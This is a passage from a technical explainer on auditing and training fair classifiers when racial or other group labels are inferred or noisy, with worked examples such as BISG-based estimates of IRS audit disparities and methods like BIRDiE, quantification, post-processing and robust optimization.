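An auditor who uses BISG has to learn about its errors from data, because nobody sets its error rates in advance. One source is a labelled subsample, a small part of the data for which the true group is known. Measuring the disparity in the subsample alone is imprecise when the outcome is rare. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one tax return in 200, so a sample of 10,000 taxpayers would contain only about 50 tax audits.

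Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, use the subsample for an easier task. They calculate two estimates on the full data, the weighted estimate and a regression of the outcome on the group probability, and use the labelled people to check whether the true gap lies between them. With well-calibrated probabilities and a large sample:

weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance of outcome and true group, among people with the same probability) / (variance of true group)

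regression gap = true gap + (average covariance of outcome and probability, among people of the same true group) / (variance of the probability)

In the tax case, the first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black people more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. If both are positive, the weighted gap is too low and the regression gap is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted gap is too high and the regression gap is too low.

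The two-neighbourhood example shows why the signs of the covariances matter. Under the policy that favours A locally, the weighted estimate of the gap is 21.6 points and the regression estimate is an impossible 135, but the true gap of 30 lies between them. Under the policy that favours B locally, the covariances have opposite signs, and the true gap of 10 points lies outside the range between the two estimates, 18.4 and 115.

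The weighted gap always equals the regression gap multiplied by a fraction that depends only on how well the probabilities separate the groups. In the two neighbourhoods, where the probabilities separate the groups poorly, the fraction is 16%. For the tax returns it is about 60%, so the range is much narrower. The two estimates always have the same sign, so the range excludes zero even when the true gap is zero. The evidence for a disparity therefore depends on the sign check, unlike with the assumption-free ranges of the previous section.

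*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, extended the method to gaps in true and false positive rates. The auditor makes the same calculations only among people with the relevant outcome, such as those who would repay, using group-membership probabilities calibrated for those people. To allow for sampling error, the range runs from the lower end of the lower estimate's confidence interval to the upper end of the higher estimate's. On voter records and a standard criminal-justice dataset, the ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

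### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The tax study covered about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each filer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Treasury economists built the labelled subsample by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant (p < 0.01).

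The weighted estimate of the IRS audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The assumption-free ranges of Kallus and colleagues could not show which group the IRS audited more.

North Carolina voters may not represent taxpayers nationwide, but reweighting them to resemble the whole country gave similar results, as did matching taxpayers to voter records in six other states. The limits were less reliable for some subgroups. Among people who didn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the sign of the second covariance was unclear, and the true gap in the North Carolina sample was slightly above the upper limit.

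Most of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the credit. The gap among them was 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 among everyone else. Black taxpayers were also more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap.

The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically, without using race. Black claimants had a higher estimated audit rate than other claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, so larger tax errors don't explain the gap either. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show what an audit would have found on a typical return. They then simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the number of audits the same.

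| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest underreported tax, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Simulated audits that targeted overclaimed credits came close to actual practice, while those that targeted all underreported tax reversed the disparity. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from claimants who hid business income, and these claimants were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer isn't eligible to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. One likely reason is that the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child,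 even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap further. It was 1.08 points when the simulation used actual overclaims of credits and 1.75 when it used predicted ones. The IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits in the short term.

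In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told lawmakers that the agency's own initial findings suggested it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate (WRVO, 2023). That September, the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its internal work had validated the research's general findings. It promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and began testing two other ways to select cases.

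By May 2024, Werfel was calling the cut in these audits dramatic (Fortune, 2024). The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some groups of returns and now picks the most productive cases as returns come in. But the poorest taxpayers are still a main target. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that middle-income earners remain the least likely to face an audit. Those figures are by income, so they don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

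### Using surnames to separate the groups

An auditor with no labelled subsample can still get a single estimate by assuming that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. BIRDiE, a method from McCartan and colleagues, relies on this assumption. If the auditor includes other characteristics, such as age, the assumption must hold among people who also share those characteristics.

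Suppose everyone in a neighbourhood is Black or white. Of the applicants with one surname, 80% are Black, and the lender approves 44% of them. Of those with another surname, 20% are Black, and the lender approves 56%. If surname itself makes no difference, each figure is a mixture of the same two approval rates:

0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × white rate = 44%

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × white rate = 56%

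The only solution is 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. There are many more surnames than races, so a large enough file provides more equations than unknowns. The auditor solves the equations for each place and averages the results, weighted by where members of each race live.

Solving the equations directly can give impossible approval rates in small samples. BIRDiE uses a Bayesian model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, and some versions share information between places. It starts from the BISG probabilities, estimates approval rates by race, and then uses each person's outcome to update the probabilities. If an applicant had a 50% chance of being Black and the lender declined the application, that chance would rise to 60% under the rates above. The method repeats the estimation and the update until the results stop changing.

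McCartan and colleagues tested this on a million North Carolina voters whose race they knew. The table shows the estimated gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race (true gap) | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimate | 24.1 points |
| Thresholded estimate | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, estimating each area separately | 47.9 points |
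| BIRDiE, sharing information between areas | 48.5 points |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimate's error. More detailed location data made the race predictions more accurate but made little difference to BIRDiE's results. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise auditors to worry more about the predictions' calibration than their accuracy.

BIRDiE can also compare racial groups among people who are similar in some other way. For example, a lender could use it to estimate approval rates by race among applicants with similar credit scores. The lender would then also have to assume that surname is unrelated to credit score among people of the same race who live in the same place.

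The surname assumption fails if someone acts on the name itself, as when a loan officer treats applicants with foreign-sounding names worse. It can also fail when a racial category is broad. Asian Americans named Gupta tend to have higher incomes than other Asian Americans, so a lender that considers income may approve them more often. The assumption can also fail when people take a spouse's surname.

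An audit can partly test the assumption that surnames are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race and place. McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin and found that some groups were still related to party registration after this adjustment. The correlations were mostly around 0.01, and adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by only one percentage point on average. Still, BIRDiE's estimate of the gap was about six points too low, so passing this check doesn't mean an estimate is accurate.

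BIRDiE and the weighted estimate generally give different results, so the choice of assumption matters. Chasalow and colleagues think BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible. This seems right for the car lender, whose model doesn't use names but does use information related to race, such as income. The weighted estimate is better when the proxies include everything the decision-maker used, as when a manager sees only the names and addresses on job applications.

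### A simpler estimator for credit approval

Fisher and colleagues apply the same idea using either the regression on group probabilities described earlier or maximum likelihood, which finds the approval rates that make the observed decisions most probable. Unlike BIRDiE, their basic version also assumes that address is unrelated to approval among people of the same race, which is doubtful for lending. They therefore suggest estimating race from surname alone, which avoids this assumption but makes the results less precise.

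They also replaced the area's overall racial mix with one that depends on the applicant's income. In their Los Angeles mortgage data, the new estimator and the new racial mix together cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The error could be larger with real surnames, because the randomly drawn surnames in this test made the surname assumption true by design.

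### Counting groups without labelling people

A fairness audit needs the number of people from each group that the lender approved and declined, but not each person's group. Quantification, a branch of machine learning, estimates such totals directly. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) apply it to fairness audits, using a separate dataset that includes people's true groups. They run the lender's model on that dataset, then train one estimator on the people it would approve and another on those it would decline.

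Splitting people this way can correct decision-dependent error. Suppose a predictor of group recognises 50% of the approved members of B but 90% of the declined ones, and wrongly labels 10% of A as B in both cases. In the example with 900 applicants in A and 100 in B, it would label 74 of the 580 approved applicants and 90 of the 420 declined ones as B. One simple method of quantification corrects each total with its own error rates:

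approved members of B = (74 − 10% of 580) / (50% − 10%) = 40

declined members of B = (90 − 10% of 420) / (90% − 10%) = 60

This gives the correct gap of 20 points. Without correction, the estimate would be 15 points. Using a single average error matrix for both sets would give 37 points, which is further off than the uncorrected estimate.

Fabris and colleagues show that the thresholded and weighted estimates are special cases of quantification, and that other quantification methods measured demographic disparity more accurately in five kinds of test. Some tests changed the make-up of the data between training and use, as happens when a lender's applicants differ from the people in its labelled dataset. The simple correction above works when the mix of groups changes, but only if the predictor has the same error rates in both datasets. The correction will be wrong if wealthy Black people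 are rare in the labelled data but common among the lender's applicants.

Quantification can also protect privacy. Two of the methods estimated disparity precisely but identified individuals' groups poorly, so a company would have less opportunity to misuse them.

### Uncertainty in corrected estimates

A corrected estimate can have a narrow confidence interval and still be unreliable. In the tax study, the 95% interval for the weighted gap was 0.81 to 0.82 points, although the true gap could be as high as 1.34. The interval accounted for chance variation in the tax returns but not for errors in the race probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues also tried the dual bootstrap of Lu and colleagues, which repeats the analysis on randomly redrawn versions of both the tax returns and the data behind the probabilities. The results were only slightly less precise. This method can account for chance errors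 in the probabilities but not for a false assumption.

McCartan and colleagues calculate intervals for some versions of BIRDiE by repeatedly drawing a race for each person from the updated probabilities, then drawing approval rates that fit those races. They warn that in large samples even small violations of the assumptions matter more than the uncertainty these intervals measure.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, instead ask how wrong the probabilities might be. Their method is for medical algorithms, where a common measure is the false negative rate, the share of people with a condition whom the algorithm misses. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the algorithm misses 40 of them. The average probability of being Black is 40% among the patients it missed and 25% among those it caught. The weighted estimate therefore counts 16 missed and 15 caught Black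 patients, a false negative rate of 52%. They derive the bias in this estimate:

bias = [(1 − w) × f × e₁ − w × (1 − f) × e₂] / s

Here w is the group's weighted false negative rate, f is the false negative rate for all patients, and s is the group's share of people with the condition. Among missed patients, e₁ is the average probability of group membership minus the group's true share, and e₂ is the same difference among patients the algorithm caught. If the probabilities are 10 points too low among missed patients and 5 points too high among caught patients, the estimate is 11 points too low and the true rate is 63%. If both errors have the opposite sign, the true rate is 40%.

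An auditor who can't measure e₁ and e₂ can choose a plausible range for each and report the lowest and highest corrected rates. To include sampling error, Wastvedt and colleagues repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data and report the lowest and highest confidence limits. They applied this method to an algorithm that guides osteoporosis treatment, using race probabilities from BISG. The method makes the auditor's judgement about BISG's errors explicit, but the interval can still exclude the true rate if that judgement is wrong.

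| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the error matrix | Recorded groups and known error rates | Error is independent of the decision | Error depends on the decision, or the error rates are wrong |
| Range between two estimates | Group probabilities and a labelled subsample | Both covariances have the same sign | The signs differ, or the subsample is unrepresentative |
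| BIRDiE | Names, places, outcomes and census tables | Surname is unrelated to outcome, given race and place | Discrimination by name, broad racial categories, married surnames |
| Regression or maximum likelihood | Outcomes and group probabilities | The proxies are unrelated to outcome, given race | Neighbourhood affects approval, or the probabilities barely vary |
| Quantification with separate corrections | A labelled dataset that the model can score | The predictor's error rates are the same in both datasets | Members of a group differ between the datasets |
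| Sensitivity analysis | Predictions, outcomes and group probabilities | The chosen range includes the real errors | The probabilities are worse than the auditor thought |

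## If a classifier is fair to the recorded groups, how unfair can it be to the true ones?

The corrections in the previous section apply to decisions a lender has already made. To prevent a disparity, a lender has to build fairness into its model, and it can only do so using the recorded groups. Suppose 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B apply for loans, and one label in ten is wrong in each group. The lender approves half of the people recorded as A and half of those recorded as B.

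| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A: applicants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Members of A: approvals | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Members of B: applicants | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Members of B: approvals | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A demographic parity check on the lender's own file would show a gap of zero, even though the lender approved 60% of the people truly in group A and 40% of those truly in group B.

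If the errors were independent of the decision, the shrinkage formula implies that the recorded gap would be 80% of the true gap, so a recorded gap of zero would mean a true gap of zero. In the table, however, the errors depend on the decision. All 10 members of A recorded as B got loans, compared with 56% of the other members of A. None of the 10 members of B recorded as A got loans, compared with 44% of the other members of B.

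This pattern can arise even if the labelling errors are random. Suppose every member of A has a higher credit score than every member of B, and the lender approves the top 50 people in each recorded group. The 50 approved from recorded group A all belong to A, while the 50 approved from recorded group B are the 10 mislabelled members of A and the 40 best-scoring members of B. The errors were random, but they became decision-dependent when the lender used the labels. If the model ignored the recorded group, random errors would stay independent of its decisions, and parity between the recorded groups would carry over to the true ones. Real scores overlap, so the hidden gap would normally be smaller than 20 points.

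BISG's errors aren't random. It often fails to identify wealthier Black applicants as Black, so a model that considers income and approves the same share of each recorded group may approve a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones.

### The largest gap that wrong labels can hide

Wang and colleagues prove that if a model meets a fairness constraint for a recorded group, it can violate that constraint for the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between the groups' shares of people with any given combination of features and outcomes, such as "earns over $50,000 and would repay".

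violation for a true group ≤ total variation distance between the true and recorded groups

For demographic parity, the violation is the difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. The model bases its decisions on people's features, so the approved people are those whose features fall in a particular set. The approval rates of the true and recorded groups therefore can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions.

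Calculating this distance directly requires data on the true groups' features, which a lender rarely has. But Wang and colleagues also prove that if a recorded group is the same size as the true one, the distance is at most the mislabelling rate, the share of the true group's members who have the wrong label. The table shows why. True group A and recorded group A have 90 people in common and differ only in the other 10, so:

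true rate for A − recorded rate for A = 10% × (approval rate of members of A recorded as B − approval rate of members of B recorded as A)

The difference in brackets can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the two rates for A can't differ by more than 10 points. In the table, the difference is exactly 100 points. The true rate for A is 10 points above the overall rate and the true rate for B is 10 points below it, so both violations reach the limit and the gap between the groups is 20 points. The mislabelling rates alone therefore can't guarantee a smaller limit in general.

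The mislabelling rate is much easier to estimate than the distance. A lender could estimate it from a sample with true and recorded groups but no features or loan decisions. If the lender assigns everyone in a ZIP code to the most common group there, it could use census data to calculate how often that is wrong.

The condition about group sizes matters a great deal for minorities. In the earlier example with 900 members of A and 100 of B, random errors in a tenth of the labels left 180 people recorded as B, half of them members of A. Suppose the lender approves those 90 members of A, none of the 90 members of B recorded with them, and 410 true members of A from the 820 people recorded as A. Both recorded groups have an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 56% for A and zero for B. Only 10% of all labels are wrong, but half of the people recorded as B belong to A, so the total variation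 distance for B can be as large as 50 points.

The limit can also look reassuring when approvals are rare, because it is in percentage points. If the lender approved only 5 people in each recorded group of 100, all 10 approved people could be members of A. Nobody in B would get a loan, but the gap in approval rates would be 10 points, half the limit.

The same reasoning works for true positive rates if the lender counts only people who would repay. This explains why a group predictor that was wrong for 2% of applicants could hide an 8-point gap in the earlier example from Bharti and colleagues. All of its errors fell among the repayers, where it mislabelled 10 of the 250 people in each group, or 4%, and the two error rates add up to 8 points. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that cases this bad are unlikely. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies the same problem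 for many overlapping groups, such as combinations of age, race and sex, when the auditor knows how often each proxy is wrong. It examines whether a model's predictions are right on average within each group (multiaccuracy) and whether they are calibrated there (multicalibration).

Even independent errors weaken a guarantee when the constraint allows some disparity, as most do. Suppose two groups are equal in size, 30% of the labels are wrong at random, and the lender allows a recorded gap of up to 5 points. Under the shrinkage formula, the recorded gap is 40% of the true one, so a true gap of 12.5 points would pass.

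This probably explains part of what Wang and colleagues found when they changed between 10% and 50% of group labels at random in two datasets. In one test, they trained a model to identify people earning more than $50,000 among 48,842 US adults. Their fairness constraint allowed the true positive rates for white people, Black people and everyone else to be only slightly below the overall rate. A model trained without the constraint missed this target by 2.3 points for the worst-off group. A model trained with the constraint and the true group labels met it with 4.7 points to spare, and its error rate was 14.6%, compared with 14.5% for the unconstrained model.

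Models trained on the altered labels still met the constraint for the recorded groups, but their violations for the true groups grew with the number of wrong labels. The same happened in a test on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, grouped by education. In both tests, the models trained on wrong labels were about as accurate as those trained on true ones, so a lender couldn't detect the violations by monitoring its error rate.

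### Adjusting a finished model

A lender doesn't have to retrain its model to make it fairer. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method, known as post-processing, that makes a finished model meet equalized odds by changing some of its decisions at random. The method uses only the model's decision and the person's group. For each group, the lender chooses a probability p of keeping an approval and a probability q of turning a refusal into an approval. The group's new true positive rate is then:

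new rate = p × old rate + q × (1 − old rate)

The false positive rate changes in the same way. The pairs of rates the lender can reach for that group, across all possible values of p and q, form a parallelogram when one rate is plotted against the other. To meet equalized odds, the lender needs a point in both groups' parallelograms. A linear program finds the one with the fewest wrong decisions, or with the smallest weighted sum of errors if some mistakes are worse than others.

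In the table from the first section, groups A and B had true positive rates of 80% and 70% and false positive rates of 30% and 20%. The best solution is to cancel one in 11 approvals in group A and approve one in 11 of the people turned down in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 72.7% and a false positive rate of 27.3%. This adds about seven wrong decisions among the 200 applicants.

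The lender needs group labels both to choose the probabilities and to apply them. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens if the labels are wrong when the lender chooses the probabilities but right when it applies them. An employer could be in this position if it set up the method with data from a third party and then asked each new applicant for their group. They prove that neither gap gets larger if two conditions hold:

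- Among people with the same true group and outcome, the recorded group is unrelated to the original model's decision.
- Among people with the same outcome, the mislabelling rates of the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither rate is 100%.

The condition on mislabelling rates is mild, since labels assigned by coin toss would satisfy it. The proof also gives a limit on the gap that remains:

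remaining gap ≤ original gap × (2 − p_A − p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of correct labels, as in the shrinkage formula, but calculated only among people with the same outcome. This factor and the shrinkage factor add up to 1, so if wrong labels make the gap the lender measures a fifth smaller than the true gap, at most a fifth of the true gap remains after the correction.

The table shows the results of applying the method to the same 200 applicants when a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. The gaps in true positive and false positive rates are the same size in every row.

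| Labels used | Gap in each rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10 points | 48 |
| True labels throughout | 0 | 54.5 |
| Wrong labels to choose the probabilities, true labels to apply them | 2.0 points | 53.3 |
| Wrong labels throughout | 3.4 points | 53.0 |

Wrong labels tend to lead to slightly fewer wrong decisions than true ones because they make the original model look fairer than it is, so the method changes it less. If the labels were random, the recorded groups would look alike and the method would leave the model unchanged. Awasthi and colleagues at first conjectured that, under their conditions and with a reasonably useful original model, wrong labels would never make the result less accurate than true labels would. They later found small exceptions, including a simulation in which the error rate rose from 40% to 40.7%.

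The car lender has only inferred labels when a customer applies, so it falls under the last row, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### How the correction can backfire

If the labels are less accurate than coin tosses, which is unlikely to happen by accident, the method corrects in the wrong direction. If every label were swapped, the lender would cancel approvals in group B and add them in group A, and the 10-point gaps would grow to 18 points.

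Group-label errors related to the original decision are a more realistic danger, and very few are enough to do harm. To adapt a counterexample from Awasthi and colleagues, suppose groups A and B each have 2,000 people who would repay and 2,000 who would default. The model approves 1,300 of the repayers in A, 1,200 of those in B, and no defaulters, so the true positive rates are 65% and 60%. Now suppose the lender's only errors are to record 105 of the 700 declined repayers in A as members of B. Only 1.3% of all the group labels are wrong.

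Moving these 105 people from recorded group A to recorded group B raises the true positive rate of recorded group A to 68.6% and lowers that of recorded group B to 57.0%, so a 5-point gap appears to be almost 12 points. The method therefore cancels about 17% of the approvals in A. When the lender applies this correction to the true groups, the rate for A falls to 54%, while B stays at 60%. The 5-point gap in favour of A becomes a 6-point gap in favour of B, and the lender turns down about 220 more people who would have repaid.

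BISG can make this kind of error, because white people in poor, mostly Black areas are more likely both to be mislabeled and to be declined. An audit with this problem overstates a disparity, so a lender that acts on the audit can create a disparity in the opposite direction.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their theorem on a survey of 1,885 people. They guessed each person's sex from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and used other information to predict whether the person had used various drugs in the past decade. The guesses about sex were wrong 40% of the time, but post-processing with them still usually reduced the gaps between men and women. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. It also rose when they used the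 correct labels, so they attribute the increase to the small sample.

In another experiment, they altered labels only for people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, which breaks the independence condition. On the US income data, the gaps then grew sharply even with a moderate number of errors.

They consider the independence condition fairly natural, citing the example of predicting race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. That judgment seems too generous for the car lender, since BISG's errors are related to income even within a racial group. The condition is much safer to assume when the errors come from deliberate randomization, as at LinkedIn.

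### Fairness to the most probable group

The simplest approach, used by many lenders and researchers, is to assign each person to their most probable group and treat that group as the true one. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove by counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that this can fail even when the probabilities are exactly right. They study models that predict a number, such as a credit score, where demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in each group.

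In one counterexample, adapted here to lending, each group has 100 people with scores between 0 and 1. In group A, 80 people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the other 20 score from 0.75 to 1. In group B, 60 people score from 0.5 to 0.75 and 40 from 0.75 to 1. Anyone who scores up to 0.5 must be in A, and anyone who scores higher is more likely to be in B. The lender labels each person with the more likely group, so it mislabels only the 20 high-scoring members of A.

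To equalise the recorded groups, the lender adds 0.3 to the scores of people recorded as A and subtracts 0.2 from the scores of people recorded as B. Scores in both recorded groups now run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so any cut-off approves the same share of each. But the 20 members of A wrongly recorded as B are all in the top half of recorded group B. If the lender approves everyone above 0.55, it approves 60% of A and 40% of B, the same 20-point gap as in the example at the start of this section. Group A had mostly low scores before the adjustment, so here too the lender has overcorrected.

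The other counterexample starts with a rule that is fair if the lender knows the true groups. Scores run evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B. The rule adjusts them with a different formula for each group:

adjusted score for A = 0.75 × score + 0.25

adjusted score for B = 1.5 × score − 0.5

Adjusted scores then run evenly from 0.25 to 1 in both groups, and half of each group is above 0.625. But a lender that has to guess each person's group would label everyone with an original score above 0.5 as B, because such scores are twice as common in B. It would then use B's formula for the top half of A, and only 25% of A would be above 0.625, compared with 50% of B. These are exactly the people whose original scores were above 0.75, so the correction achieves nothing for a lender using this cut-off.

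Generali Lince and colleagues suspect that researchers already knew this could happen, but they couldn't find a published proof. They also saw it in a simulation, where using the most probable group left most of the original gap between the groups. When they predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether most residents were white, this approach gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an existing method that doesn't guess each community's group.

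Assigning each person to their most probable group treats someone with a 51% chance of belonging to B the same as someone with a 99% chance. Generali Lince and colleagues instead propose using the probabilities to adjust the predictions.

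## Which training methods protect the true groups, and at what cost?

A lender usually can't correct its group labels one by one, but several methods let it account for the errors when it trains its model. These methods require different kinds of knowledge about the errors, and the ones that assume the least can reduce accuracy the most.

### A stricter tolerance

The simplest method changes one number. When errors are independent, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by the shrinkage factor. Lamy and colleagues therefore turn a limit on the true gap into a stricter limit on the recorded one:

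recorded gap ≤ tolerance × (p_A + p_B − 1)

In the earlier example of 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, with a tenth of the labels wrong at random, p_A is 98.8% and p_B is 50%, so the factor is 0.49. A lender that accepts a true gap of 5 points must keep the recorded gap to about 2.4 points. If it allowed a recorded gap of 5 points, the true gap could reach about 10. The lender can then use any training method that lets it set a limit on the recorded gap. For equal opportunity, it calculates p_A and p_B only among people who would repay.

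Lamy and colleagues tested this adjustment on COMPAS, a dataset of people with criminal convictions that researchers use to predict reoffending. They flipped 15% of the race labels at random and trained models with various tolerances. The adjusted models roughly met each tolerance for the true groups and were only slightly less accurate than models trained on the true labels. Models trained without the adjustment clearly exceeded the tolerance. Trying to correct individual labels before training reduced accuracy much more than the adjustment did.

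The lender doesn't need to know the error rates exactly. If it estimates the factor as 0.55 when the true value is 0.49, the true gap can reach 5.6 points instead of 5. In a second test on law students, Lamy and colleagues found that reasonable estimates of the error rate gave results close to those from the true labels.

Small limits are also hard to check, which is a bigger difficulty. With 1,000 applicants, the recorded gap in the example has a margin of error of about 8 points, more than three times the 2.4-point limit. The lender would need about 11,000 applicants just to reduce the margin to 2.4 points.

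The guarantee also covers only two groups and only models that don't use the recorded group as an input. As the previous section showed, when a model uses the labels, random errors in them can become dependent on its decisions. The method suits labels that a company has randomized for privacy, but BISG labels fail the independence condition even if the model ignores them.

### Correcting the approval rates during training

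One factor isn't enough for three or more groups, because labelling errors can widen some gaps while narrowing others. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use the whole error matrix instead. For each model the training procedure considers, they multiply the recorded counts by the inverse of the matrix, as an auditor would, and apply the fairness limit to the corrected approval rates.

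The ratio of the lowest group's approval rate to the highest must be at least, say, 0.8. When approvals are rare, this is stricter than limiting the difference between the two rates, because the ratio is zero whenever one group gets no loans, even if the difference is small.

The table applies the correction to one possible model in the example with 900 members of A and 100 of B.

| | Applicants | Approvals | Approval rate |
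|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 820 | 451 | 55% |
| Recorded as B | 180 | 81 | 45% |
| Members of A, after correction | 900 | 497 | 55% |
| Members of B, after correction | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The ratio is 0.82 for the recorded groups but 0.63 for the true ones, so the training procedure would reject this model under a limit of 0.8.

This approach also works for measures that a stricter tolerance can't easily handle, such as the false discovery rate (the share of approved applicants who default). The shrinkage factor for that measure depends on which applicants the model approves, so the lender can't calculate it before training.

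Celis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their model fits the training data at least as well as the best model that is fair to the true groups. They also prove that its ratio for the true groups in that data falls short of the target by at most three times a margin the lender chooses. The probability depends on the amount of data, the error rates, model complexity and group size.

The proof requires far more data than any lender has. Suppose two groups each have 10% of their labels wrong, and at least a tenth of all applicants are both approved and in the smaller group. For a linear model with ten inputs and a ratio within 0.15 of the target, the formula gives no useful guarantee until there are almost 400 billion applicants. The method may work well with much less data, but only experiments can show that.

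If the matrix is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the matrix. In one experiment by Celis and colleagues, the true error rate was 30% in both groups and the target ratio was 0.9. Their method came close to the target with the correct rate, and the average ratio was still about 0.8 with estimates below 15%.

A wrong matrix does no harm if the lender requires exact parity. For example, if every recorded group has a 50% approval rate, the corrected rates are also 50%, whatever matrix the lender uses. If the errors are independent, parity between the recorded groups implies parity between the true groups, so the stricter tolerance and the corrected constraints matter only if the lender allows some disparity. But if the errors depend on the decision, the true groups' approval rates can differ even when the corrected rates are equal.

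### Preparing for the worst case

Wang and colleagues developed two methods that don't assume independence. Both use robust optimization, which looks for a model that meets its constraints under every possibility the lender can't rule out.

The first method needs only an upper limit on each group's mislabelling rate. If the recorded and true groups are the same size, that limit also applies to the total variation distance between them. Training then requires the model to be fair to every group within that distance of the recorded one, including the least favourable. A model that meets this requirement is fair to the true groups, whichever people are mislabelled.

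This protection can severely restrict the choice of model. Suppose two groups are equal in size and 10% of the group labels in each are wrong. The lender requires each group's approval rate to be no more than 5 points below the overall rate. In the worst case, a true group's rate is 10 points below its recorded rate, so equal approval rates in the recorded groups aren't enough. The only models that meet the requirement approve everyone or at most 5% of applicants.

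With a tolerance of 15 points, more models would pass, but the recorded rate could be only 5 points below the overall rate, because the method in effect subtracts the mislabelling rate from the tolerance. If the errors were independent, multiplying the tolerance by the shrinkage factor would leave a limit of 12 points. BISG mislabels about a third of Black voters in North Carolina and Florida, and at that error rate even a tolerance of 30 points would be too strict for most lenders.

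The second method, soft group assignments, uses more information to rule out some of these worst cases. The lender needs a labelled dataset that shows what share of each recorded group belongs to each true group, but it doesn't have to include loan decisions or the model's inputs. For each model, a linear program finds the least favourable way to divide the approved and declined applicants among the true groups, given those shares. The method applies the assumption-free ranges of Kallus and colleagues during training.

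Suppose A and B each have 100 members, and the only errors are 20 members of B recorded as A. The lender approves half of each recorded group, which is 60 of the 120 people recorded as A and 40 of the 80 recorded as B. Everyone recorded as B is in B, so the true approval rate for B must be between 40% and 60%. The first method uses only the fact that a fifth of B's members have the wrong label, so it would have to allow for any rate from 30% to 70%.

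Recorded and true groups can be different kinds of categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of using country of residence as evidence of the language someone speaks at home.

An ideal version of the second method provably finds a nearly optimal model that nearly meets the constraints. But it must repeatedly solve a problem that may be too hard for a computer, and it produces a random mix of models. Celis and colleagues object that such a mix can meet a fairness target on average even if one of its models falls far short. The practical version replaces the hard step with a linear program and a small adjustment to the model, but it has no such proof.

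In the previous section's tests, where Wang and colleagues altered labels at random, both methods met the constraints for the true groups on average at every error rate. Both also made more wrong predictions than a model constrained on the recorded groups, and the gap grew as the error rate rose. The first method was generally less accurate than the second. Because the labels were altered at random, both methods lost accuracy by guarding against decision-dependent errors that the tests didn't include.

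### Using only the clearest cases

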